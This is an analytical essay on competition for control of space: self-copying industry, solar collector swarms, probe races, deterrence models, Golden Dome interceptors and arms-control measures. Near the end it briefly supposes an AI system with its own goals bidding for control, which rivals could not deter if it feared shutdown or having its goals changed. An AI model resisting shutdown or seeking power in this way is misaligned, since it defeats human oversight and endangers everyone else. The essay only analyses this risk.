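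Self-copying machines could occupy the whole asteroid belt quickly. If each occupied asteroid sent machines to 100 others, and each generation took four years to build and travel, three generations would reach a million asteroids in 12 years. Keeping others off them would be much harder, since the leader would have to detect and stop every incoming spacecraft.

Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* suggests that distance and energy requirements would make a full assault difficult, but that one side could cut off supplies, bomb cargo ships and jam radio signals until the other gave up. A mine that needs chips from Earth would be very vulnerable to these tactics, but self-sustaining industry would not, so the ability to repair and copy machines locally would help an actor keep an asteroid as well as exploit it.

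### Could collectors near the Sun shade everyone else's?

In the forum post on three stages of competition, Stone argues that an actor could take sunlight from its rivals by building collectors between theirs and the Sun. The rivals would respond by building even closer to the Sun, and this race would continue until the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool. The actor with the best design might end up with most of the light.

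Inner orbits are valuable because sunlight is 100 times as strong at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, so an actor needs only a hundredth of the collector area for the same power. But it is very hard to shade a particular rival from there, because the Sun is 1.39 million km wide. The full shadow of a collector one kilometre across would end about 11 km behind it. At the Earth's distance, the collector would block less than a trillionth of the sunlight.

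To black out a single target at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a shade a tenth as far from the Sun would have to be 1.25 million km across, 90% of the Sun's width. It would also circle the Sun in under 12 days, so it would soon move out from between the Sun and the target.

A swarm of solar collectors could dim the sunlight for everyone further out by covering a large share of the sphere around the Sun. Covering 1% would reduce their collectors' power by about 1% on average. Covering half would take 1.4 million billion square kilometres of collectors at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. If these were as heavy as those in the plan to dismantle Mercury, they would weigh more than twice as much as the whole asteroid belt. Much thinner ones might be feasible, but either way, serious shading would come near the end of construction, when the leader already had overwhelming power.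 Shading therefore wouldn't explain the leader's advantage, though it could help the leader eliminate its rivals.

Earth would also lose sunlight, and losing even 1% of it would noticeably cool the climate. Every country would have a reason to object, including those with no interest in space.

Shading could even work against the first mover. If the leader filled an outer orbit with ordinary panels, a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build closer to the Sun and block the leader's light. At a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat, dark panel would reach about 770°C, far too hot for ordinary solar cells, while a mirror that absorbed only 5% of the light would stay near 220°C. The innermost workable orbit would be safest from shading, but nobody can be sure which orbit that is until collector technology stops improving.

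### Could someone build a swarm in secret?

Stone suggests that a builder could work behind the Sun or hide thin collectors by turning their edges towards the Earth. A collector can stay edge-on only briefly without losing power, because it has to face the Sun to get full power. It is then edge-on to the Earth only when the Sun and the Earth are at right angles as seen from the collector. In an orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth's, this happens twice in each circuit of the Sun as seen from the Earth. In a circular orbit further out, it never happens. A collector could stay hidden for longer by turning away from the Sun, but it would lose power.

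Hiding behind the Sun is more practical, because a machine in an orbit almost exactly like the Earth's could stay there for years. But a spacecraft a quarter of the way around the same orbit would have a clear view of it. Solar observatories have already flown that far from the Earth, although they were observing the Sun and not searching for small machines.

A swarm could become important while still small by astronomical standards. Collectors covering 40,000 square kilometres, about the area of Switzerland, would supply as much energy as humanity now uses if they were one-third efficient and as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If they were sheets of one square kilometre that scattered a tenth of the light, each would be roughly as bright as a kilometre-wide asteroid, which survey telescopes can find at that distance in a dark sky. Astronomers know of fewer than 1,000 near-Earth asteroids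 that large, so they would probably notice 40,000 new objects of that brightness. Mirror-like sheets that reflected most of the light away from the Earth would be harder to find.

At a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, only 400 square kilometres of collectors would produce the same power, and they would be much harder to see. From Earth, they would never appear more than 6 degrees from the Sun, so its glare would always hide them. Space-based instruments that observe this region can detect bright comets but would probably miss a single collector.

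Waiting for the whole swarm to become visible would be a mistake. All the energy it absorbed would eventually escape, mostly as heat. But that heat would not match the glow of the solar system's dust until the swarm was catching about a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, which is two million times as much power as humanity uses.

Stone's idea is therefore weak for collectors in Earth-like orbits and stronger for those close to the Sun. Even there, rivals could watch for launches and for material arriving from Mercury or the asteroids, though a telescope could not show what the collectors were for.

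### Racing to other stars

Anders Sandberg, one of the two researchers behind the Mercury plan, later studied what would happen if two groups raced to settle the universe. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that both groups have perfected their technology, can turn matter entirely into energy, and cannot seize anything the other has already claimed. If a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them, their speed is

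v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Putting half the mass into probes gives 87% of light speed. Putting in only a tenth gives 99.5%, but leaves a fifth as many probes.

If both groups start at the same time, the richer one wins because it can send probes of the same mass to all the same stars and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could respond by sending a few very fast probes to the best stars. But if the richer group anticipates this, it can do the same and still arrive first. The poorer group's best chance is therefore to surprise its rival, perhaps by launching early in secret.

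Limits on speed would reduce this advantage. Dust hits a faster probe harder, gas heats it more, and it needs more fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 87% of light speed would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload. Once both groups reached the speed limit, extra resources could produce more probes but not faster ones, and launching first would matter more.

Leaving first does not guarantee arriving first. A group should wait for a faster probe whenever

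L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance, v₁ is the speed available now, v₂ is the later speed and d is the delay. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.4 light years away. A probe at 10% of light speed would take 44 years to get there, and one at 20% would take 22, so waiting would pay if the faster probe was ready within 22 years.

A small difference in speed can cancel a one-year head start almost everywhere in the galaxy. Suppose the leader's probes travel at 80% of light speed and a rival's leave a year later at 81%. The rival overtakes the leader 65 light years out. Only a few thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars are within that distance.

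The group that goes straight for the furthest stars can also lose to one that first collects resources nearby. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes 200 light years at 83% of light speed, and they arrive after about 240 years. The second group's probes could reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If the second group first gathers material from nearby stars and then launches faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. It needs to gather for at least seven years to win, but if it gathers for more than 40, the first group's lead is too big.

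The first group could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself, so the example mainly shows that local resources are important. Stone makes the same argument about the solar system, claiming that an actor building a Dyson swarm would beat one using its resources to reach Alpha Centauri.

Over even longer distances, a group can outrun its rivals permanently. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies far enough away recede too fast for any probe launched now to reach them, and this limit is closer for slower probes. A fast group could therefore settle galaxies that a slow group can never reach. Growing richer later would not help the slow group catch up if it had missed its chance to launch. Sandberg notes that a large enough head start can have the same effect, even if the group that leaves first has slower probes.

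A one-year head start adds very little to what an actor can reach. Sandberg estimates that probes travelling at nearly light speed could reach about 15 billion light years, and waiting a year shortens that distance by roughly one light year. The delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, or two galaxies out of 10 billion.

Speed matters much more than leaving early, so actors with better technology and more resources would have the advantage. If probes stop often to refuel, the distance they can reach is roughly proportional to their speed. At 80% of light speed, they could reach about half the volume available at light speed, and at 99% they could reach 97%. A group travelling at 99% would therefore have nearly half the reachable universe to itself, even if it left a million years after a group travelling at 80%.

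### Why distance might favour defenders

Sandberg assumes that nobody can seize a claim, because its owner could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, leaving the attacker with a loss. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more detailed argument for lasting claims, which Rob Wiblin presented in 2026 for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each civilization uses all the energy of its own galaxy, and the weapons obey known physics.

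The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by stars across its galaxy. The target would get no warning, because no signal can outrun light. Wiblin says the laser could destroy the Earth in a few microseconds, although his figures work out to about a millisecond. It would be hard to aim, because the attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit stars and planets, which follow predictable paths, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

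The same defence is weaker over shorter distances. The table shows how far a target would drift, ignoring gravity, if it changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after the light the attacker uses to aim had left it.

| Distance between attacker and target | Time until the beam arrives | How far the target has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
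| Earth to Mars, at the furthest | 44 minutes | 2.6 km |
| The Sun to Alpha Centauri | Nearly 9 years | About 280,000 km |
| Our galaxy to Andromeda | 5 million years | About 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |

A small change of course is enough to dodge an attack from another star, but is nearly useless over the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Millidge's argument therefore does very little to support the idea that one actor could hold the Moon, the asteroids or a swarm of collectors around the Sun. A large swarm also has trouble dodging, because its collectors are big and thin and must stay near a star whose position is known.

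The attacker could instead launch solid projectiles at close to light speed and let them steer as they approached. At 90% of light speed, they would arrive over 250,000 years after the light from their launch, so a watchful defender could have that much warning. The defender could make them miss without destroying them, by using a laser to burn their surfaces, blind their sensors and push them slightly off course. This takes far less energy than launching them.

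To conquer a settled galaxy, an attacker's ships would have to carry a lot of fuel for braking, and their exhaust would reveal them to the defender for thousands of years. They would then face a civilization with all its industry at hand, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, because an attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain.

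This conclusion depends on the defender having prepared. The defender has to spread its people and industry among moving habitats, give up some of the efficiency of collectors around stars, maintain huge networks of sensors and lasers, and keep the ability to strike back.

### Why the first arrival might still lose

A probe that has just reached a star would have none of these defences. It would be a small machine looking for an asteroid to mine, and a rival arriving soon afterwards could destroy it or settle elsewhere in the system. Stone thinks fighting would favour the attacker for perhaps 20 years, until the first arrival had built a basic swarm.

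The lead that the first arrival at a star needs in order to hold it depends on how fast its industry can grow there. With a one-year lead, machines that double in number every month would multiply about 4,000-fold before a rival arrived. If they doubled every two years, they would increase by only about 40 percent, and a rival with a larger probe could be stronger on the day it landed.

Some attackers might not want to conquer anything. Wiblin accepts that an attacker with ideological motives might value destruction for its own sake. Sandberg's threat to burn the resources would not deter such an attacker, because it would want them destroyed. Some physicists have considered vacuum decay, in which space itself would fall into a lower-energy state and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible or whether anyone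 could cause it. If someone could, a defender spread out within a galaxy would still lose everything, though the attacker would gain no resources and would probably destroy itself too.

The argument is also uncertain because it covers only lasers, projectiles and ships, the weapons people can imagine today. A strategist in 1900 might have analysed artillery and battleships well and still said nothing useful about nuclear missiles. Unknown technology could help either attackers or defenders, so this is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion, not to believe the opposite. The argument also leaves out software attacks, which could be sent by radio and would not need to carry fuel.

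There is no data on any of this, and the few estimates are personal guesses. Stone guesses that in a war between two stars with Dyson swarms, an attacker would need about five times, and possibly 20 times, as much energy as a defender.

### What the balance does to a head start

Stone's lower guess still shows how the balance between offence and defence affects early claims. If attacking takes five times as many resources as defending, an actor with more than a sixth of all resources can hold out against everyone else combined. Early claims then last as long as their owners keep defending them.

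This protects the follower as well as the leader. With yearly doubling and a one-year head start, the leader gets 67% of a shared resource and the follower 33%. The leader then has twice as much as the follower, far short of the fivefold advantage it needs to conquer it. Strong defence would preserve the unequal split but would also stop the leader from taking the rest. With doubling every three months, the leader would have 16 times as much as the follower and could take everything.

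If attacking took only a third of the resources that defending does, the follower with 33% could overwhelm the leader with 67%, and the leader could overwhelm the follower even more easily. Whichever attacked first might win, so an early claim would be safe only until a rival could attack it.

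## Could rivals deter or stop a bid for control?

Rivals can discourage an early actor from bidding for control of space, or stop it partway, before its position becomes unbeatable. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm an actor for what it does, for example by cutting off trade with any country that closes off the Moon's ice. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping landers ready to set down beside the early actor's mine. Punishment may also hurt the rivals who carry it out, so the early actor may doubt that they would follow through. Denial depends more on rivals' capabilities than on their willingness to suffer harm.

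### When would an actor hold back?

A small model shows what deterrence has to overcome. An actor gains V if its bid for control succeeds and loses F if rivals stop it. S is the value of waiting, and q is the chance that rivals stop the bid. The actor tries if

(1 − q)V − qF > S

so rivals can deter it only if q is above (V − S)/(V + F). The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Situation | V | F | S | q needed to deter |
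|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Very large prize | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Modest prize, with fear that a rival will move first | 100 | 50 | −20 | 0.80 |
| Very large prize, with much harsher punishment | 1,000 | 650 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Very large prize, with a good share for those who wait | 1,000 | 50 | 370 | 0.60 |

Rivals can deter a bid for the modest prize even if it has nearly a 40% chance of success, but to deter a bid for the very large one, they have to get its chances below 6%. To bring the threshold back to 0.6 through punishment alone, they would have to make the punishment 13 times as severe, and they may have none that large short of nuclear war. Making waiting more attractive has the same effect. An actor that expects 37% of the prize without a fight has much less reason to gamble, though it has to believe that its rivals will still honour the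 bargain decades later.

Deterrence is harder when an actor fears that a rival will seize control first, because waiting then has a negative value. Even an actor with no wish to dominate anyone may then try to seize control. If waiting looks as bad as failing, so that S = −F, the threshold is 1 and only certain failure would deter the actor.

Deterrence depends on the actor's own estimate of q, so a secret weapon can't discourage a bid, though it might stop one. In the model, rivals punish the actor only if the bid fails. They could also punish a successful actor, but that threat would be harder to believe because retaliation wouldn't undo the result and the winner could hit back.

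### Threatening satellites in return

Threatening to retaliate against an attacker's satellites is less likely to deter countries that depend little on satellites. SpaceX alone operates about two-thirds of all working satellites, while North Korea has almost none. In *Resilience from Above*, Garretson (2026), a retired US Air Force officer, argues that a nuclear explosion in low orbit would do some countries little harm, and he thinks such a country could use the threat of one for blackmail.

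The same inequality would at first help rivals restrain a leader, because a leader with a large fleet in low orbit has more to lose there than they do. Fear of debris adds to this restraint but would matter less to an actor that had moved its most valuable machines to the Moon or the asteroids.

Rivals also need to know whom to punish. A satellite can fail because of an attack, a solar storm or a bad battery, and its owner usually can't inspect it in person. After the cyberattack on Viasat's network in February 2022, Western governments took until May to formally blame Russia. An industry that doubled every month would grow more than fivefold in that time.

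Jamming and other reversible attacks are easier to threaten believably because they kill nobody and leave no debris. Rivals could interrupt a leader's control links for an hour as a warning, then for a day. But a determined leader might put up with such attacks because they do little lasting damage.

Rivals can also retaliate on Earth, with sanctions, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on launch sites. These are much more painful, but bombing a spaceport over the loss of a few satellites could start a wider war, so a leader with nuclear weapons might reasonably doubt that rivals would take that risk.

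### Does orbit favour the attacker?

The offence–defence balance is whether it costs less to take or destroy something than to protect it. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman (2024), a US Space Force major, argues that the balance in orbit increasingly favours attackers. He notes that the United States spent $40 million to $60 million in 2008 to destroy a failed spy satellite worth hundreds of millions. He also notes that a GPS satellite costs about $497 million, while experimenters used a $420 radio to block a nearby drone's GPS reception.

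Goodman expects the advantage to grow as satellites become more mobile and easier to track. Operators have less reason to save fuel when their satellites can refuel, so they can approach other satellites more freely. Better tracking makes it harder for defenders to hide their satellites. Even a stockpile of rockets for replacing lost satellites can look threatening, because the same rockets could launch weapons.

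Goodman's GPS comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because interrupting reception near one drone achieves much less than disabling a $12 billion constellation. He also uses "offence dominant" to mean that attacking is easier than usual, and accepts that attacking may still be harder than defending.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, *Space and Defense*, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from classical military theory. On Earth, defenders can hide, dig in and stay close to their supplies, while attackers tend to lose strength as they advance. Kleitz argues that space removes most of these advantages because it is transparent and remote. Defenders would therefore have to counterattack at once, which Kleitz calls a "parallel offensive". Kleitz accepts that this could increase the temptation to strike first, but thinks deterrence and arms control can limit the danger.

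The argument about supplies applies better to satellites than to self-sustaining industry, which makes its own supplies. Kleitz's case is therefore weakest for actors with self-sustaining industry, the ones rivals would most want to stop.

Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing costs. A $67 million rocket carried about 50 Starlink satellites, each costing up to $500,000 to build, so building and launching each one cost about $1.84 million. The type of missile used in the 2008 shot cost about $9.5 million, roughly five times as much as a Starlink satellite in orbit. Losing one satellite would also barely affect Ukraine's communications, because the terminals there would connect to another.

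Goodman and Van Son rely on the same American anti-satellite shot but disagree because they apply it to different targets. If destroying one satellite costs $50 million, the attack is worth the money against a spy satellite but not against a Starlink satellite. Russia has jammed Starlink but hasn't shot down any of its satellites, which fits Van Son's argument. But Russia has good reason to avoid a war with the United States, so its restraint doesn't show that cost was the main obstacle.

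Cheaper weapons could reverse Van Son's result. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) cites a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, on small missiles fired from the ground at undefended interceptors in orbit. In that study, the attacker had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1, although the missiles China and Russia have built probably cost much more than those in the study. A nuclear explosion or a successful cyberattack could also affect thousands of satellites at once, so the price per satellite would hardly matter.

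Attackers have the advantage when a country depends on a few expensive satellites, as it often does for missile warning. Thousands of cheap satellites favour the defender if the attacker has to destroy them individually. But a large constellation can still be fragile if its satellites share a weakness, such as a software flaw or low tolerance for radiation.

### Rebuilding from above

Garretson considers how the United States could recover from the worst case, a nuclear explosion that disabled nearly everything in low orbit within weeks. Trapped radiation could keep disabling replacement satellites for about a year and a half. Experimental methods of clearing the radiation might shorten this to several months. Most American launches also depend on two main sites, which an enemy could attack at the same time.

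Garretson's solution is to rebuild with material from the Moon and nearby asteroids. Robots would make solar cells and large antennas, then assemble them in higher orbits, away from the worst radiation. He estimates that four Starship flights could deliver an electromagnetic launcher to the Moon, and that it could throw a ton of material into space every two hours, or 4,380 tons a year. An enemy could then no longer win by destroying low orbit and the launch sites. It would also have to attack the factories in space, and attacking them first would give warning of the other strikes.

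This is deterrence by denial, and the logic is sound if the factories exist. Garretson thinks the United States could have this ability within a decade. That looks optimistic, because nobody has built any part of such a supply chain on the Moon, and he says NASA's spending on the relevant technology is less than 2% of what it spends on its Artemis lunar programme.

Rivals would also have reason to fear the plan, because an industry that could survive the loss of America's launch sites could survive the best means other countries have of restraining it. Garretson himself says the plan would bring the United States "unchallenged dominance in space", so Beijing could see the factories as aggressive even if Washington saw them as defensive.

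### How long could rivals still stop a leader?

In its early years, an industry beyond Earth would depend on places its rivals could reach. Its machines would come from factories on Earth, leave from a few launch sites and receive instructions through ground stations. Rivals could withhold chips, sabotage a factory, jam the control links or destroy a launch pad. If the industry still imported its chips, cutting them off would end its exponential growth, and its existing machines would gradually break down.

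Rivals lose their ability to stop the leader as it becomes less dependent on Earth. Destroying launch sites no longer stops the leader's machines from multiplying once they can make their own chips, and when AI can run them without instructions from Earth, jamming a ground station only isolates them. Stockpiles could protect the leader sooner, because a base with three years of spare parts can outlast a two-year blockade.

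Rivals could punish a state long after they had lost the ability to stop its machines in space, because its people, cities and government would still be on Earth. They could not punish an AI system without a homeland in this way, so stopping it in time would matter even more.

A peaceful build-up gives rivals no clear moment to act. The first lunar factory might make oxygen and the tenth might make solar panels, and each would probably be lawful. Rivals may not have evidence that the leader wants control until it is almost too late to stop it.

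Suppose the leader's rivals would lose 50 units through war or reduced trade if they acted against it, and 200 units if it dominated them. The expected benefit of acting is the chance that the leader seeks domination, times the chance of stopping it, times 200.

| Year | Chance that the leader seeks domination, as rivals see it | Chance of stopping it | Expected benefit of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
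| 1 | 5% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 30 |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 12 |

The benefit of attacking never reaches 50, so the rivals never attack, even though they come to think domination is more likely than not. If they would lose 1,000 by being dominated, the benefit in year 5 would be 150, and they would have good reason to attack. Very large stakes therefore make both a bid for control and a preventive war more likely.

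History suggests that countries usually hesitate to attack powerful rivals. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A leader in space would probably be more like China than Iraq, or stronger than either.

### What is Golden Dome?

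The most ambitious plan for weapons in orbit is part of Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its space-based interceptors would be a constellation of satellites that ram missiles whose engines are still burning, before the missiles can release warheads and decoys. No such constellation exists yet.

In August 2026 twelve contractors passed ground tests of their interceptor technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Space Force wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, according to *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome ready*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, plans to finish the first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems. It is meant to defend against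 attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders. He plans to finish a second stage, with newer technology, by 2035.

The interceptors may never go into production. Guetlein has said the programme will not build them if they prove too expensive or too hard to scale up (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*). He puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system fulfilling Trump's entire order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. Congress has provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors, but the Arms Control Association reports that a further $18 billion for Golden Dome now looks unlikely. A former defence official has warned that the programme's cost and close association with Trump could end it after he leaves office (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD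 Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

The CBO's version has 7,800 interceptors but could engage only ten missiles at once (TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). It needs so many because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are always too far away to help. Lair and colleagues use a model that amounts to

N = n × 4πR² sin L / πr²

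Here N is the number of interceptors needed, n is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius and L is the highest latitude the constellation covers. The distance r is roughly how far an interceptor can fly in the time available, plus the radius of the launch area. Halving r makes N four times as large.

The table shows their results for interceptors that fly at 4 km per second and leave 30 seconds after a launch.

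| Target | Missiles at once | Time to intercept | Interceptors | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical fast North Korean missile | 4 | 70 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| China's densest silo field | 110 | 160 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| A field of Russian Sarmat missiles | 34 | 315 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

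The cost estimates are very optimistic because they are based on a price of only $1.3 million per interceptor, excluding launch. The Russian case looks cheap partly because it allows interceptions as late as 100 seconds after the engines stop, when many warheads would already have separated.

### How have China and Russia responded?

On 14 September 2026, the United States announced that it had weapons in orbit. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the weapons could defend American forces but wouldn't say what they were. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell thought they were probably jammers (Xinhua, *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space*, 2026). China warned against turning space into a battlefield, and Russia called for space to be free of weapons (Geo News, *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed*, 2026).

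In October a Russian foreign ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, said Golden Dome would soon put strike weapons in space. He also cited a remark by America's top general about possible combat near the Moon, according to the state news agency Sputnik's *俄外交部：美拟在太空部署杀伤兵器* (2026).

China and Russia have done more than protest. In *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, Novelly (2026) reported on 5 December that China had tested a satellite-based weapon on its Shiyan-33 satellite. Russia has tested a missile whose warheads can each steer independently, so an interceptor could hit only one of them once they had separated.

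Lair and colleagues describe several other ways to defeat interceptors. One is a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, which might weigh just 5% more than a slower-burning one. China could also regularly fire cheap research rockets that look like missiles, so that the United States uses up its interceptors on them. More dangerous responses include putting mines in orbit and preparing to explode a nuclear weapon there. They conclude that the interceptors would provide a costly and brittle defence while encouraging these responses.

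The CBO also says that its system "would not be an impenetrable shield" and couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). But Russia and China have to plan for what it might become. Even a poor shield could worry them if they feared that the United States would strike first and use it to stop their few surviving missiles.

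### Could interceptors block launches?

Stopping satellite launches would take far fewer interceptors than stopping missiles. A rocket like the Falcon 9 needs about eight and a half minutes to reach orbit, so an interceptor that left 30 seconds after liftoff would have 480 seconds to reach it. At 4 km per second, it could cover 1,920 km. With that range and L set to 63 degrees to include Russia's northern spaceport at Plesetsk, the formula gives about 40 interceptors to stop one rocket at a time and about 400 to stop ten. These are rough minimums, since they assume every interceptor hits and ignore the time it needs to accelerate.

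A country could defeat missile interceptors by building faster-burning missiles, but faster-burning rockets would protect a satellite launch much less. A satellite stays in orbit after its rocket burns out, so an interceptor that arrived too late could try again.

Interceptors would also avoid the main weakness of debris, which endangers everyone's rockets. Their owner could attack only its rivals' launches and so, in principle, control access to space. That is not a declared purpose of Golden Dome, but a Space Force general left open whether the technology could have other uses (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Golden Dome Will Help Create Space Superiority*).

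Keeping up a blockade would be much harder than starting one. Forty interceptors would be easy targets for a country with anti-satellite missiles, and even 400 would be far fewer than the satellites in Starlink. Each interceptor would work only once, so rivals could launch cheap decoys to use them up. Destroying a nuclear power's rocket might also start a war on Earth. But as with debris, even a short blockade could matter if the leader's machines multiplied fast enough. Rivals could use the same weapons to stop the leader from launching its first factories, so the advantage would go to whoever had working interceptors at the right time.

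### What would AI change?

AI could leave people less time to prevent a mistake. Lair and colleagues consider firing interceptors only 15 seconds after a launch, which would require heavy automation and leave practically no time for a human decision. They warn that such a system could shoot down peaceful rockets. Cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against the North Korean missiles from 5,646 to 3,830, a strong financial reason to remove the human. Golden Dome's first large tests already focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

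Goodman recalls that in November 1979 someone mistakenly used an exercise tape, and American warning systems showed a Soviet missile attack. Officers had a few minutes to find the error. Software might find it faster, but if it didn't, an interceptor with a 15-second limit would already have launched.

Unusual manoeuvres are another likely source of mistakes. At a CSIS event in May 2026, experts described five Chinese satellites that had moved together within about a kilometre of each other. An American general had called this dogfighting. Two other Chinese satellites appeared to practise refuelling in geostationary orbit, and one manoeuvre used about as much fuel as a satellite normally needs for six years. China didn't explain it. Four countries also have policies on "bodyguard" satellites, which would stay close to valuable ones and might look like attackers.

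AI could recognize patterns that people miss, but it would have to classify an enormous number of harmless events. Starlink satellites make about 800 avoidance manoeuvres a day. If software wrongly classed one in a thousand of these as hostile, it would raise about 290 false alarms a year. Physical attacks in orbit have been so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, and an automatic response could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

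Better detection could still make a hidden bid for control less likely to succeed. AI could compare launches, factory orders and telescope images to detect a build-up while rivals had time to respond. It could also find weak points in a rival's satellites, as Goodman fears. Whether AI calms or worsens a crisis may therefore depend on whether countries use it mainly to watch each other or to choose targets.

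Threats might work differently on an AI system that acts on its own goals. It might not fear death or pain, and losing one copy would matter little to it if others survived. But if it needed machines and energy to reach its goals, rivals could threaten those, as long as they could find them. Making its bid unlikely to succeed would also deter it, even if it felt no fear, provided it estimated its chances accurately.

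The value of waiting may matter more than the system's psychology. If the system expected people to shut it down or change its goals, waiting could be as bad for it as trying and failing. The threshold in the model would then be 1, and no ordinary threat would deter the system. People might lower the threshold by offering the system a future it would accept, but both sides would have to trust the offer.

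### Would inspection, notification and shared tracking help?

Inspection would be most useful before launch. Garretson says it may be hard to confirm that a satellite in orbit carries a nuclear weapon. On the ground, inspectors could use radiation detectors, and there are few enough launch sites to cover. Countries would resist showing their spy satellites to rivals, though inspectors might be able to check for nuclear material without seeing much else. A lunar factory would be harder to inspect, because the same machines could switch from making solar panels to making weapons, so inspectors would have to keep visiting.

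Notification is cheaper and would reduce the risk of someone mistaking a satellite launch for an attack. Since 2002, members of the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct have been expected to announce missile and space launches, but China hasn't joined. In August 2026, 41 states led by the United States asked for 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. China called the request a political spectacle and Russia wanted more explanation, according to RuNews24's *«Политический спектакль»* (2026). An automated defence could check each rising rocket against a list of announced launches, but an attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

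Goodman counts 117 governments, companies and other bodies already in an American arrangement for sharing satellite-tracking data. Shared tracking helps prevent collisions and makes secret approaches harder, but it doesn't reveal what a satellite carries. American officials still worry about a Russian satellite they link to a nuclear weapon, even though they can track it.

Goodman therefore recommends being more open about strategy and general capabilities, and favouring weapons better at defending than attacking. America's announcement in September fell well short of this, because it revealed that the weapons existed but gave rivals no way to judge what they were for.

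None of these measures would stop a leader by itself, but they could make it clearer to rivals when to act. States could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a factory beyond Earth that makes its own chips or a base that refuses inspectors. In the earlier example, rivals in year 5 put the chance that the leader sought domination at 30%. The expected benefit of acting was 30, less than the 50 they would lose by acting, so they did nothing. If a refused inspection raised their estimate to 60%, the expected benefit would rise to 60 and exceed that loss. If the leader let the inspectors in and they found only what it had declared, the estimate would fall and an attack would make even less sense.
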